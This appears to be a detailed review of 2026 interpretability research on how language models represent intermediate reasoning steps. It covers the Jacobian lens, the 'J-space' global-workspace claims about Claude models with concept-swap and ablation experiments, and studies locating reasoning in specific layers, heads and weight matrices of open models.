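
| Method | Reading for "spider" | Reading for "eight" |
|---|---|---|
| Fitted map | 1 | 1 |
| Averaged derivative | 1 | 0 |

The fitted map gives both words because the two entries always appear together in the final stream. The derivative for "eight" is zero because a tiny change to a spider entry of 0 or 1 never crosses the threshold.

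Averaging over many contexts helps too. "Spider" leads to "eight" only in texts about the number of legs, so this effect shrinks in the average, while the tendency to say "spider" itself is common to many contexts. Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, break down how strongly the averaged table responds to a direction into a product of three factors:

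- the average size of the direction's effect on the final stream
- how steady the effect is across later positions
- how similar the effect is in different contexts

In four open models, J-lens directions consistently scored higher than random directions on these factors.

The spider example favours the derivative, though. If the spider entry varied smoothly along a bell curve, it would sometimes be just below the threshold, where a tiny increase would switch "eight" on. The averaged derivative would then equal the slope of the best-fitting straight line. Yan and colleagues show that this equality holds whenever the stream's values follow a multidimensional bell curve. Ostrow and colleagues object that real streams are far from such a curve, because a few values are orders of magnitude larger than the rest.

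The two lenses also differ in other ways that probably matter. The tuned lens learns to predict only the next word, whereas the J-lens includes words the model may say later. The reviewer notes that versions of the J-lens restricted to a single position did only slightly better than the logit lens on the tests of intermediate steps. The choice of positions also matters, since Yan and colleagues improved the J-lens by averaging over only the 10–20% of positions with the largest derivatives.

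### Swapping "spider" for "ant"

To test whether the model uses "spider", Gurnee and colleagues exchanged it for "ant" in the stream and left everything else unchanged. They did this in three steps:

1. They put the J-lens vectors for the two words side by side in a matrix, V = [v_spider v_ant].
2. They calculated how much of each vector the stream contains, c = V⁺h, where V⁺ is the pseudoinverse of V.
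3. They exchanged the two amounts to get c′ and updated the stream to h + V(c′ − c).

For example, if v_spider = (1, 0, 0), v_ant = (0.6, 0.8, 0), and the stream is (2.3, 0.4, 5), then the stream is 2 times v_spider plus 0.5 times v_ant, with a remainder of (0, 0, 5). Swapping the 2 and the 0.5 changes the stream to (1.7, 1.6, 5). The third entry stays the same because neither vector uses it. The pseudoinverse is needed to find the two amounts because the vectors overlap. A dot product of the original stream with v_ant would give 1.7 instead of 0.5, and 1.2 of that would come from the spider vector.

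After this swap at every position, Sonnet 4.5 answered "6", which means that later layers used "ant" to find a number of legs. An answer of "ant" would have proved little, because the J-lens picks out directions that make a model say a particular word.

The researchers repeated the test on 50 two-hop questions, each time replacing the intermediate concept with a random one from the same category. They counted a swap as successful only if the right answer for the new concept became the model's top prediction. This happened in 54% of cases for Haiku 4.5 and 70% for both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Swaps along the directions from the other two lenses worked less often in all three models.

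These rates are high for such a specific change, since random damage to the stream would rarely produce the right new answer. The failures are harder to interpret, because the model may have used a shortcut, as Claude 3.5 Haiku partly did with Dallas, or the J-lens vector may have captured only part of how the model represents the concept.

The J-lens has vectors only for single tokens, so it can't represent "Tchaikovsky" properly. Gurnee and colleagues therefore built vectors for longer words by averaging the residual stream just before the model would say them. When they replaced the Tchaikovsky vector with the Beethoven one as the model answered a question about the nationality of *Swan Lake*'s composer, the answer changed from "Russian" to "German".

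An intermediate step can also be in a different language from the answer. When the researchers asked in Chinese for the opposite of "small", the English words "big" and "bigger" appeared in the middle layers. Swapping these for "long" and "longer" changed the answer from the Chinese word for "big" to the one for "long". The reviewer is more cautious about this result, because an English word and its Chinese translation probably have similar directions. English words might also rank higher because their vectors are longer.

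### Does "France" already contain "Paris"?

A similar concern applies to two-hop questions such as "The capital city of the country that makes champagne is". If the vectors for France and Paris overlap, replacing the France vector also removes part of the Paris vector, so the swap might change the answer even if the model makes no second hop from France to Paris.

In another version of this objection, the model combines a general "Frenchness" direction with directions for "country" and "capital":

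France = Frenchness + country

Paris = Frenchness + capital

The model could then work out in parallel that the question is about France and that it asks for a capital, and add the two without needing to look up the capital of France. If China and Beijing share a "Chineseness" direction in the same way, replacing France with China changes the stream by Chineseness − Frenchness, and so does replacing Paris with Beijing. The two swaps should therefore work equally well in the same layers.

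In Sonnet 4.5, swapping the intermediate concept took effect earlier than swapping the answer, by a median of about 17% of the model's depth. This suggests that the model uses "France" before it has computed "Paris". The comparison covers only questions on which the swap succeeded, so it gives little evidence about how the model answered the others.

The reviewer finds this reply convincing for the Claude models but had less success with the open model Qwen 3.6 27B. On multi-hop questions, swapping the intermediate concept had some effect, but swapping the answer always worked better. The reviewer suspects that the questions Qwen could answer were too easy and involved pairs like France and Paris that really are related in this simple way. If so, some apparent two-hop reasoning may need only one step, and researchers have to check the timing for each model and set of questions.

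Shared directions don't easily explain some of the other experiments. In one, Sonnet 4.5 was given a series of choices between A and B, ending in A. The prompt said that the last outcome had made it happy or sad, and asked it to consider repeating or switching its choice. At the final full stop, the J-lens showed words like "repeat" after a happy outcome and "switch" after a sad one. Swapping the two reversed the model's choice in both cases. There is no obvious reason for the direction for "switch" to contain "B", since switching would mean choosing A if the last choice had been B.

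### Arithmetic steps appear in order

A calculation with several steps gives a more detailed test of timing. For "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =", a model that works step by step should compute 21, then 42, then 49. Gurnee and colleagues tracked these numbers at the last token in Opus 4.5. All three started to rise in the J-lens ranking after the first third of the layers. The number 21 reached the top around layer 71, followed by 42 about eight layers later and 49 in the last few layers.

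They checked the order without using the J-lens. To replace the first intermediate result, 21, with another number, they averaged the stream over many prompts with each result and added the difference between the averages to the stream at a single layer. This changed the answer only around layer 71. Replacing 42 in the same way worked around layer 79, and replacing 49 worked only in the last few layers. Because two different methods gave the same layers, the order is unlikely to be an artefact of the lens. The exact spacing is less certain, since they examined only 25 evenly spaced layers.

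Swaps in Sonnet 4.5 also show that later layers treat the intermediate results differently:

| Swap | Calculation it implies | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| 42 → 63 | 63 + 7 | 70 |
| 21 → 63 | 63 × 2 + 7 | 133 |
| "doubled" → "tripled" | 21 × 3 + 7 | 70 |

Each swap raised the implied answer from a negligible probability to the model's top prediction. The first two swaps inserted the same number but produced different answers, so the model applies the remaining steps to the number, rather than the number simply pushing the model towards one output.

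The J-lens doesn't show the whole calculation. Swapping 4 or 17 had almost no effect, so the model seems to do the first addition in a form the lens can't read. When the researchers traced what led to the final answer, most of the influence came from parts of the stream that the J-lens vectors didn't account for.

### A rhyme planned in advance

An intermediate result can also be a word planned for later in the text. Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the first line of a rhyming couplet, which ended in "grab it", and the model wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the second line began. In 25 other poems, the researchers activated features for either "rabbit" or "green" as the planned word, and the model ended its line with that word 70% of the time. But they found features for planned words in only about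 half of the poems they examined.

Gurnee and colleagues tested whether the planned word also influences the words before it. After "The soldier marched into the night," Sonnet 4.5 continued with "Prepared to face the coming fight." At the start of that second line, the J-lens already showed "fight". When they swapped it for "light", the model wrote "morning light" instead of "coming fight", changing the word before the rhyme to suit the new ending.

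The reviewer considers the rhyme and arithmetic results among the more compelling. Neither replicated in Qwen 3.6 27B, possibly because of mistakes in the replication or because Qwen is a weaker model.

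## Does a small part of the stream serve as a working memory for reasoning?

Exchanging "spider" for "ant" changed the stream along only two directions, and Sonnet 4.5's answer changed with it. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al.) uses the name "J-space" for the part of the stream that a few J-lens vectors can describe. The paper argues that the J-space works like the "global workspace" of cognitive science, a small shared store that many specialised systems in the brain can read. Most of the stream lies outside the J-space, and would then serve processing that the model can't report or put to new uses.

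If they are right, the comparison with working memory fits a small part of the stream much better than it fits the whole.

### What belongs to the J-space

The J-lens gives every token in the vocabulary its own vector, and there are more tokens than the stream has dimensions. Adding enough of these vectors in the right amounts could produce almost any stream vector. Gurnee and colleagues therefore count a vector as part of the J-space only if it is a weighted sum of a few J-lens vectors, usually at most 25, with no negative weights.

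Suppose a stream has two dimensions and the vocabulary has three words, with J-lens vectors 120° apart: (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). If a sum may contain only one of these vectors, the J-space consists of three rays that start at zero. For a stream of (2, 1), the nearest point on any ray is (2, 0), which is the stream's J-space part, and (0, 1) is left over. If a sum may contain two vectors, the J-space covers the whole plane and nothing is left over. The definition therefore needs a limit on the number of vectors, and Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that the number they chose is somewhat arbitrary.

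In this example, the J-space part makes up 80% of the stream's squared length. It is far smaller in Claude models, where it never explains more than 10% of the stream's variance.

### Global workspace theory

Bernard Baars proposed the theory in 1988. It holds that the brain has many specialised systems, such as those for vision, movement and language, which work in parallel and mostly in isolation. A piece of information becomes conscious, in the sense that a person can report it and reason with it, when it enters a shared workspace that all these systems can read. The workspace can hold only a little information at a time, so pieces of information compete to enter it.

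Anthropic invited Dehaene and Naccache, neuroscientists who helped develop the best-known neural version of the theory, to comment on the paper. Their commentary, *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, describes two signs of entry into the brain's workspace. One is ignition. About a quarter of a second after a strong enough stimulus, activity suddenly spreads through the brain and sustains itself, while the response to a weaker stimulus dies away. The other is limited capacity, which is why someone absorbed in a task can fail to notice a person in a gorilla suit.

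### A small part with a large effect

To test whether the J-space has a special role in reasoning, Gurnee and colleagues needed vectors for intermediate steps that didn't come from the J-lens. They took 90 two-hop questions with unstated intermediates such as China. For each intermediate, they averaged the stream over prompts that hinted at it in different ways, then subtracted the average for all intermediates. They split each resulting vector into its J-space part, which held 10–15% of the variance, and the remainder, and swapped one intermediate for another along each part separately.

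| What they swapped | Answers that followed the swap |
|---|---|
| The J-lens vectors for the two words | 60% |
| The J-space part of the averaged vectors | 61% |
| The remainder | 28% |
| The remainder, with the concept's J-space content held fixed | 6% |

The last row explains most of the 28%. When the researchers changed only the remainder, later layers apparently computed the new concept from it and wrote that concept into the J-space. When they blocked this, changing the remainder had little effect.

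They found a similar split when they asked the model to think of something, such as a sport, and then name it. Swapping the J-space part of one item for that of another, such as "soccer" for "rugby", put the new item among the model's top five answers in 59% of cases. Swapping the remainder, which held about 93% of the variance, did so in only 5%.

The J-space can have a large effect despite its small variance because the J-lens selects directions for their effect on later layers. Ostrow and colleagues prove that the stream can therefore vary arbitrarily little or arbitrarily much along those directions. Removing the J-space part of a vector removes the directions that, on average, do most to make the model say particular words. This largely explains the soccer result, where the test was whether the model would say the word. It less easily explains why replacing China with France makes the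 model give facts about France, since those answers are different words from the ones swapped.

### Holding a concept in mind

People can keep a thought in working memory while they do something else. Gurnee and colleagues asked Sonnet 4.5 to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying the sentence "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall". In the middle of "crookedly", the J-lens showed "orange". When they asked the model to work out 3² − 2 instead, the J-lens showed "nine" and, in later layers, "seven". Neither task showed up in the sentence the model wrote.

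Part of this is priming. Mentioning a concept in the prompt put it in the J-space almost as often as telling the model to think about it. Telling the model not to think about the concept hardly reduced how often it appeared there, but telling it that the concept was irrelevant did in every model tested, so the models have some control over what enters the J-space.

Another experiment suggests that this control applies mainly to the J-space. The researchers showed the model JavaScript code and asked it to imagine that the code was Python. The word "python" rose sharply in the J-lens. The researchers also used a probe for Python code with its J-space part removed. This probe responded strongly to real Python but barely changed when the model was asked to imagine Python, so the model had added a label without changing how it represented the code.

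Holding something in mind may also mean something different in a transformer than in a person. The instruction stays in the text, so attention can retrieve it at every new token and the J-space doesn't have to hold it, whereas a person who has lost track of a thought has no such record to go back to.

### Tasks that use it and tasks that don't

According to global workspace theory, well-practised skills run without the workspace. To test for an equivalent in Sonnet 4.5, Gurnee and colleagues gave it eight passages and several tasks that all depended on the passage's language. They then swapped that language for another in the J-space at the positions of the question. For a Spanish passage, swapping "Spanish" for "French" had these effects:

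| Task | Normal answer | Answer after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author who wrote in it | García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Give its word for "hello" | Hola | Bonjour |
| Name the currency before the euro | Peseta | Franc |
| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
| Say whether the passage switches language (it contains a French sentence) | Yes | Yes |

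The language's name appeared in the J-lens about equally often in all of these tasks, so its presence there doesn't mean the model is using it. This makes it hard to read a model's reasoning from the lens alone.

The swap left the positions of the passage unchanged, so the model could still have used "Spanish" from there when it continued the text. But the same information was available when it had to name the language, and its answer then matched the swapped-in word.

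In the line-width task, the information wasn't in the J-space until the model needed to report it. Language models keep track of how many characters a line contains so that they can break the next line at the right place. When Sonnet 4.5 continued a passage with lines of fixed width, no numbers appeared in the J-lens, and swapping numbers in the forties for numbers in the sixties didn't move the line break. When the researchers asked for the width of the line, numbers appeared at 20 positions. The model answered "46", or "65" after the swap. When they asked for the first letter of that number, it answered "F", or "S" after the swap. The same pattern held on 11 passages.

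The failed swap during line breaking is weak evidence by itself, since exchanging vectors that are hardly present can't change much. More importantly, the model can count characters elsewhere in the stream and bring the result into the J-space when a question requires it. Gurnee and colleagues haven't identified the mechanism.

A further experiment tested naming a concept separately from avoiding it. The model read 63 sentences that hint at something, such as one about croissants, the Louvre and an iron tower, and had to name either the country or a different one. Removing the vector for "France" in layers 38–54 barely affected naming, but the model failed to avoid "France" about five times as often. Removing it in layers 75–92 made the model less likely to say "France" in both tasks. The model therefore seems to use the vector in the earlier layers to decide what not to say, and in the later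 layers to say the word.

### What survives when the J-space is gone

Gurnee and colleagues also removed the ten strongest J-lens vectors at every position, whatever they were, over a range of layers. They spared words that the model was about to output, so that they wouldn't simply prevent it from giving its answer. On ordinary text, this changed most next-word predictions far less than it changed answers to two-hop questions. They then tried 14 tasks:

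| Result after the heaviest ablation | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Almost unchanged | Multiple-choice knowledge questions, finding the odd one out, extracting answers from a passage, judging sentiment, judging grammar |
| Well below the smaller model Haiku 4.5 | Two-hop questions, analogies, open trivia questions, decoding a Caesar cipher, summarising, translating, writing sonnets |
| Depends on whether the model writes out its steps | School maths, with and without written reasoning |

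Accuracy on two-hop questions fell to almost zero. The researchers conclude that without the J-space, the model can parse and classify text but can't reason flexibly.

Another description fits the table nearly as well. The model picks from a few options or copies words from the passage in all the tasks that survived, and has to produce its own answer in all those that failed. Open trivia questions are among the failures, even though they often need just one fact, which shouldn't take much flexible reasoning. Since the ablation removes directions for words, it may harm the production of words as well as thinking. Sparing the directions for words the model is about to say reduces this problem, but doesn't protect a word it will need a few tokens later.

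Gurnee and colleagues have no way to predict whether a new task will depend on the J-space. They suggest that automatic tasks could be defined as those that don't depend on it, but then the claim that automatic tasks bypass the J-space would be true by definition.

### One concept, many uses

A workspace should let many processes use the same item. If "France" is a shared item, replacing it with "China" should change the answer to any question about the country. In Sonnet 4.5, the same swap changed the capital to Beijing, the language to Chinese and the continent to Asia.

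Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, argues that if the model kept a separate copy of the country for each kind of question, the swap would have changed at most one answer. This is slightly overstated, because several copies could overlap with the J-lens vector for "France". Still, processes with quite different outputs clearly respond to this direction.

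The full test covered 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and number words. The swap produced the right new answer in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when the researchers doubled its strength. At normal strength, it worked best with countries (42 of 48 trials) and never worked with number words (0 of 48). Failures were most common when the original concept was only weakly present in the J-space before the swap. The model may handle small numbers outside the J-space, or represent them along directions other than the J-lens vectors for the corresponding words.

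The weights give further evidence of sharing. Gurnee and colleagues fed single directions into the next MLP layer and measured the size of its output. In the middle layers, J-lens vectors produced outputs up to about ten times as large as random directions did, while the write directions of individual neurons produced outputs no larger than random ones did. This is a rough measure, since an MLP normally receives many directions at once. Some amplification is also expected because the lens favours directions whose effect grows from layer to layer, as Ostrow and colleagues show.

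The evidence from attention heads is harder to explain in this way. The researchers looked for heads that copy J-lens vectors from one position to another strongly and without mixing them up, and selected the best 1% in the middle layers. When they rotated the whole set of J-lens vectors at random, which keeps the angles between them, they found no comparable group of heads. They then ablated the selected heads:

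| Measure | Selected heads removed | Random heads removed |
|---|---|---|
| Top 25 J-lens words that stayed in the top 25, at the worst-affected layers | 67% | 86% |
| Positions where the predicted next word changed | 5% | 2% |

The selected heads therefore matter much more for what is in the J-space than for the next word. They also affect how well the model does on a test in which researchers add the vector for a word such as "lightning" while the model reads a prompt, then ask the model what thought it has detected. With all its heads intact, the model named the right word up to 54% of the time. Removing the selected heads cut this to 9%, while removing random heads did not lower it.

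### How much fits

Gurnee and colleagues measured the J-space's capacity by rebuilding the stream from J-lens vectors, adding vectors until another one improved the reconstruction no more than a random direction would. This typically took about 25 vectors at a single position and layer.

The interference rule given earlier suggests why it might be hard to fit in many more. Anthropic hasn't published Claude's width, so this example uses 4,096. If 25 equally strong and nearly perpendicular vectors share 10% of the stream's squared length, each has a strength of √(0.1/25), or 0.063 times the stream's length. The typical noise is 1/√4,096, or 0.016 times that length, so each vector is about four times as strong as the noise. If 100 vectors shared the same 10%, each would be only about twice as strong as the noise.

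The 25 vectors represent fewer than 25 separate thoughts, because some of them are related. After reading only the word "shark", the model had "whale", "fish", "ocean" and "submarine" in its J-space. To count unrelated items, the researchers gave it lists of 80 random words and checked at each comma which of the words it had read were among the top 25. About six were present across the middle range of layers combined, but only one or two at any single layer. Older words dropped out as new ones arrived.

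In lists of related words, almost all 80 words were present after the model had read the first few, including words it hadn't reached yet. The model had evidently identified the category instead of storing each word separately. When a list switched from animals to colours, the animals disappeared within a few words.

Commenting on an earlier draft, Dehaene and Naccache objected that 25 concepts would be far more than the three or four items human working memory typically holds. They suggested that the J-space might hold something closer to one overall "state of mind". The list experiments, which Gurnee and colleagues added later, support this. But the similarity to human memory is limited, because an unrelated word that drops out of the J-space is still available to attention at its original position, as all the letters were in the N-back task.

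Weaker evidence suggests that contents compete for room. When Sonnet 4.5 had to concentrate on citrus fruits and farm animals together, both appeared at the same token about as often as expected by chance. When it had to concentrate on citrus fruits and solve 3² − 2, the two rarely appeared together. At tokens where one was present, the other was too in only 9% of cases, compared with 29% expected by chance. The answer to the calculation still appeared somewhere in the sentence in 72% of trials, down from 95% when the model had only the calculation to do. This interference is fairly mild compared with that in people, who usually have to delay one of two demanding tasks when they try to do both at once.

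### Where it begins and ends

The J-space seems to function as a workspace only where the J-lens is most informative, between about 38% and 92% of the model's depth. Several measurements give roughly these limits. Before layer 38, the lens's readings are noisy and rarely stay the same from one token to the next. After layer 38, the readings concentrate on a few words, and the same concepts often remain for several tokens. In the last few layers, the lens mostly shows the word the model is about to output.

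All of these measurements use the J-lens, so the apparent start at layer 38 could simply be the point where the lens begins to work. An experiment on ambiguous words offers some independent evidence. Gurnee and colleagues took sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit" followed by a country, and replaced the country's embedding with a mixture of two:

mixture = (1 − α) × country B + α × country A

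They increased α from 0 to 1 and measured, without the lens, whether the stream at each layer was closer to the one country A alone would produce or the one country B alone would produce. In early layers, the stream moved gradually from B's to A's as α increased. From around layer 38, it stayed close to one country's stream and then switched abruptly to the other's.

This resembles ignition, and Dehaene and Naccache had asked for a test of this kind. It is evidence that something changes at layer 38, but not that the change is specific to the J-space, because the rest of the stream made the same switch slightly later and less sharply. It also doesn't show that the two meanings compete for limited room, since a network that just sorts inputs into categories might also settle on one of them. Gurnee and colleagues say it remains unclear whether the competition they observe matches that in the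 brain.

### What single words leave out

The J-lens has vectors only for single tokens, so the J-space is an incomplete picture of any real workspace. On two-hop questions whose intermediate was a longer word, reading and swapping that word with the J-lens both became less reliable as its number of tokens increased. Averaged vectors for whole words, like the one for Tchaikovsky, worked about equally well at every length, so in these cases, at least, the problem lies in the J-lens.

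Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, wrote one of the responses that Anthropic invited, which appear in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026). *A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper*, cited in the previous section, distinguishes the J-space from the "cognitive space" that it approximates. A model needs consistent directions for concepts that many of its parts produce and use, but there's no reason for each of these concepts to match one token.

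A single Chinese token can stand for a whole phrase that would take several tokens in English. In Qwen 3.6 27B, Nanda and two colleagues found Chinese tokens meaning "what does it mean" and "this sentence" in the J-lens when the model read puns, poems, crossword clues and other ambiguous text. Pushing the stream away from these tokens made Qwen less likely to recognise a pun. These results are preliminary, but they suggest that a model may represent what it is trying to work out as well as what it concludes.

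A list of words also doesn't record which words belong together. The experiments on labels showed that models store these links in the stream, so a working memory for reasoning has to include more than the J-space as Gurnee and colleagues define it.

### A workspace without a loop

In the brain, signals travel back and forth between regions and can keep a thought active for some time. A transformer has no such loop within a forward pass, and Dehaene and Naccache consider this a key difference. They also expect the brain's workspace to depend on special neurons with long connections, whereas the J-space shares its dimensions with everything else in the stream. They consider this second difference unimportant for what the system can do.

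Gurnee and colleagues reply that layers can imitate a loop for a limited number of rounds. A network with 50 layers can imitate 50 rounds, after which the model has to write a token and continue from there. This may make little difference for a short calculation such as (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, but it matters a great deal for longer reasoning, because a written token conveys much less than the stream.

Dehaene and Naccache also proposed tests that psychologists use on people. One uses the finding that people can learn to connect two events separated by a gap only if they are conscious of the connection. Anthropic tried an equivalent with word sequences in which the first word, such as "violin", determines the last, such as "river". In preliminary results, ablating the J-space made the model worse at predicting the last word when other words came in between, but not when the two were adjacent.

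### What another laboratory could reproduce

Most of the evidence comes from Claude models, whose weights are not public. Nanda's group computed its own J-lens for Qwen 3.6 27B and repeated some of the tests. Apart from those on two-hop questions, rhymes and arithmetic, the results were mostly positive:

| Test | Result in Qwen |
|---|---|
| Changing what the model reports by a swap | Weak but positive effect |
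| Holding a concept in mind on request | Moderate success |
| Finding intermediate steps in multilingual prompts and prompts with typos | Replicated |
| Separate blocks of layers | Similar, but less distinct, with four or five blocks |

Nanda counts this as a replication of the core claims and finds the paper's evidence for some kind of working memory overwhelming. But the three tests that failed or gave unclear results bear most directly on reasoning. Independent evidence so far supports the claim that the J-lens can read concepts from other models more strongly than it supports the claim that those models reason with them. Nanda doesn't report repeating the ablation on the 14 tasks or the tests of attention heads.

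### Function and experience

Whether the J-space works like a global workspace depends on how the model uses information. This is separate from whether the model experiences anything, and Gurnee and colleagues take no position on that. Anthropic says the results don't show whether Claude feels anything. Nanda has no strong opinion on the comparison with a global workspace, and says the paper did little to change his views on whether models are conscious.

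Dehaene and Naccache go further because, in their theory, being conscious of something is simply having it in the workspace. They conclude that Claude has many of the ingredients of conscious processing, though it lacks a body, lasting memories of its conversations and probably any sense of being the same self over time. They expect some critics to argue instead that the theory must be wrong, because Claude has a global workspace and obviously feels nothing. The experiments can't settle this disagreement because both sides could accept every result.

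The J-space seems to help Sonnet 4.5 write about experience in general, whether that experience is attributed to the model or to a person. When Gurnee and colleagues ablated the J-space while the model described its stream of consciousness, the model still wrote fluently, but in a much more detached and mechanical way. The same thing happened when it described how a person feels on opening a letter from someone they haven't heard from in years.

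## Which layers and heads matter most for reasoning?

In Claude models, the J-space seems to work as a store for reasoning in more than half the layers. Several groups have looked for a narrower location in open models and have pointed to the middle layers, the late layers, a few percent of the attention heads, and a single type of weight matrix.

### Abstract rules in the middle layers

"Cat dog dog cat" and "oil pig pig oil" share no words, but both follow the pattern ABBA. If a layer represents the pattern rather than the words, it should represent the two sequences similarly. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models*, using several such patterns and two sets of words. They trained a probe on what each layer adds to the stream for one set of words, then tested it on the other set. It recognised the pattern best in the middle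 layers, where a similar probe for individual words did worse. When the model solved maths problems, its streams also varied along fewer dimensions in these layers. The results were similar in five models with 4 to 14 billion parameters.

The researchers also looked for heads that combine information. While a model solved ten school maths problems from GSM8K, they recorded the length of each head's output vector at every token. For each pair of heads, they calculated how much information the two lengths together gave about the lengths at the next token that neither gave alone. High-scoring heads were most common in the middle layers. In Gemma 3 12B, removing heads from highest score to lowest reduced accuracy the most, removing them in random order reduced it less, and removing them from lowest to highest reduced it least.

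This experiment is better evidence than the score, which ignores what the vectors contain and is based on only ten problems. Recognising ABBA is also a simple task that a model can do by checking which words repeat, so the probe results may not apply to multi-step reasoning.

### Heads that read and heads that decide

Nguyen, Dang and Inoue (2026), in *Localizing Circuits for Deductive Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models*, studied longer chains of reasoning. They gave five models facts such as F and K and rules such as "F and K imply E", and the models wrote out each step. Most tokens in these solutions were easy to predict. The exceptions were mainly tokens where a model chose which fact to use, whether to add another, or which rule to apply.

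To find the heads behind a decision, the researchers changed a fact or rule so that a different choice became correct. They then copied one head's output from the original run into the changed run and measured how much of the original preference returned:

recovery = (Δ_patched − Δ_changed) / (Δ_original − Δ_changed)

Δ is the score of the originally correct token minus the score of the newly correct one. If Δ is 4 in the original run, −2 in the changed run and 1 after patching the head, then patching has reversed half of the drop in Δ.

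In Llama 3.1 8B, patching 30 of the 1,024 heads (about 3%) just before each decision restored nearly all of the preference for the right fact or rule. For the decision whether to add another fact, it restored 60–85% of the preference. The sets of heads for different decisions partly overlap. Patching about 3% of heads was also enough in the other models. A single head in Llama restored more than 30% of the preference for the right rule.

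The heads that read the facts and rules from the prompt are in earlier layers. Patching the top 30 of them usually restored much less, probably because other heads carry the same information. The decision heads are spread over a wide range of layers. In Llama, which has 32 layers, some of the strongest heads for matching a rule's conditions were in layers 13 and 14, and some of the strongest for choosing a rule or a fact were in layers 17, 18, 28 and 30.

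Removing about 3% of heads, chosen to cover all three decisions, reduced the share of correct reasoning steps almost to zero in every model. Removing random heads did far less damage. Without the chosen heads, the models still wrote in the right format, but phi-4's accuracy on two existing logic tests fell to 35% and 41%, close to guessing. Scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, fell less. These heads are therefore important for this kind of deduction, though not used only for it. Because the models wrote down every step, each decision required just one choice, so the experiment doesn't show where a model would carry out several unwritten steps in a row.

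Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) sorted heads into more categories in *Cognitive Mirrors*. They labelled each of 3,402 short questions with one of eight functions, such as retrieval or calculation, and trained a classifier to recognise the function from the heads' outputs in six models. The heads that the classifier relied on for retrieval were mostly in the middle layers, while those for maths were more often in later ones. When the researchers suppressed the retrieval heads in Llama 3.1 8B, 8% of retrieval answers stayed close to the originals, compared with 85% when they suppressed random heads.

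However, the heads assigned to a type of question don't always affect its answers most. In the same model, suppressing the retrieval heads changed more answers about stored knowledge than suppressing the stored-knowledge heads did. In Llama 3.2 3B, 80% of maths answers survived the loss of the maths heads, but only 70% survived the loss of random heads.

### Skipping late layers

To skip a layer, researchers let the stream pass through unchanged, so that xₗ = xₗ₋₁. Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *What does RL improve for Visual Reasoning?*, skipped each of the 28 layers of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, one at a time. The model also accepts images, but they tested it on written problems from GSM8K and MATH500, a set of competition problems. Skipping layers in the last third generally caused the most errors. The model could write at most 128 tokens per answer, which is short for competition maths, so some of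 these errors may be solutions that were cut off before they were finished.

Li and colleagues also studied reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding correct answers. They concluded that its benefits depend on the middle and late layers, but their results don't clearly support this. In one experiment, this training raised the score on written maths from 26 to 34. The score still reached 34 when they kept the late layers fixed during training, 36 with the early layers fixed, and 38 with the middle layers fixed.

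They also copied layers from models trained with reinforcement learning into the versions from before that training. In one case, copying only the early layers raised the maths score from 60 to 79, higher than the fully trained model's 62. The training results don't consistently favour any region, so the skipping test is the main evidence for the importance of late layers.

### The matrix that attention heads write with

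Shao and Wu (2025), in *Who Reasons in the Large Language Models?*, proposed that reasoning depends mainly on W_O, the matrix that turns a head's mixed values into an addition to the stream. They compared ordinary Qwen2.5 models with versions trained further on written reasoning. In the 14- and 32-billion-parameter models, W_O had changed at least twice as much as any other type of matrix.

They then transplanted matrices between two models with 1.5 billion parameters and tested them on the 30 problems of AIME 2024, a maths competition. Before any transplant, the ordinary model solved two problems and the reasoning model solved seven. The ordinary model solved six when given the reasoning model's W_O in every layer, but none when given the reasoning model's query, key and value matrices or its MLP layers. However, the gain from W_O was only four problems, and transplanting W_O brought no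 notable gain at 7 billion parameters.

For larger models, the researchers trained only some of the weights, using 1,000 worked solutions. The percentages of correct answers for the 32-billion-parameter model were:

| Weights trained, besides normalisation | AIME 2024 | MATH500 | GPQA Diamond (science) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 16.7 | 83.6 | 48.5 |
| Embedding and unembedding | 20.0 | 75.6 | 44.4 |
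| Those two and W_O | 36.7 | 89.0 | 52.0 |
| Those two and all four attention matrices | 30.0 | 88.6 | 52.5 |
| Everything | 36.7 | 90.6 | 59.1 |

Training only W_O produced most of the improvement in maths, but less than half of it in science. The researchers didn't run the same test with only W_V or only the MLP layers, so training another part of the model might have worked just as well. What a head copies depends on the product W_O W_V, so it is hard to attribute the improvement to either matrix alone.

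Shao and Wu also set W_O to zero in 26 of the model's 64 layers. The model could still hold a conversation, so they suggested that W_O handles reasoning while the other parts handle conversation. But setting W_V to zero, which removes the heads' output in almost the same way, also left conversation intact. The result is therefore better evidence about attention in those layers than about W_O. Every layer has its own W_O, so the proposal doesn't identify the depth at which a model reasons.

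### Running a block of layers twice

If a block of layers does useful reasoning, running it again might help. In a ten-layer model, repeating layers 4–6 gives the order 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9, 10. Repeating layers requires no training or new weights. It can work because the layers share one residual stream, so layer 4 can often make some use of what layer 6 has written.

*LLM Neuroanatomy* (Ng, 2026) describes how a version of Qwen2-72B with seven middle layers repeated reached first place on a public leaderboard of open models in mid-2024. According to *RYS XLarge*, the model's description page, its score rose by 17.7% on a test of multistep reasoning about stories and by 8.2% on hard maths problems, but fell by 2.1% on following instructions. Its average score rose by 2.6%. In *How I topped the HuggingFace open LLM leaderboard on two gaming GPUs* (posted as dnhkng, 2026), Ng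 reported that repeating a single layer did nothing and repeating too many made the model worse. Ng concluded that training produces circuits that work only as a whole block.

Panuganti (2026), in *CircuitProbe*, tried to predict which block to repeat from how much each layer changes the stream. Panuganti then tested the repeated blocks on 250 maths and logic questions:

| Model | Parameters | Normal score | Score with repeated block | Change in correct answers |
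|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.5 billion | 40.0% | 42.4% | +6 |
| TinyLlama | 1.1 billion | 16.4% | 26.4% | +25 |
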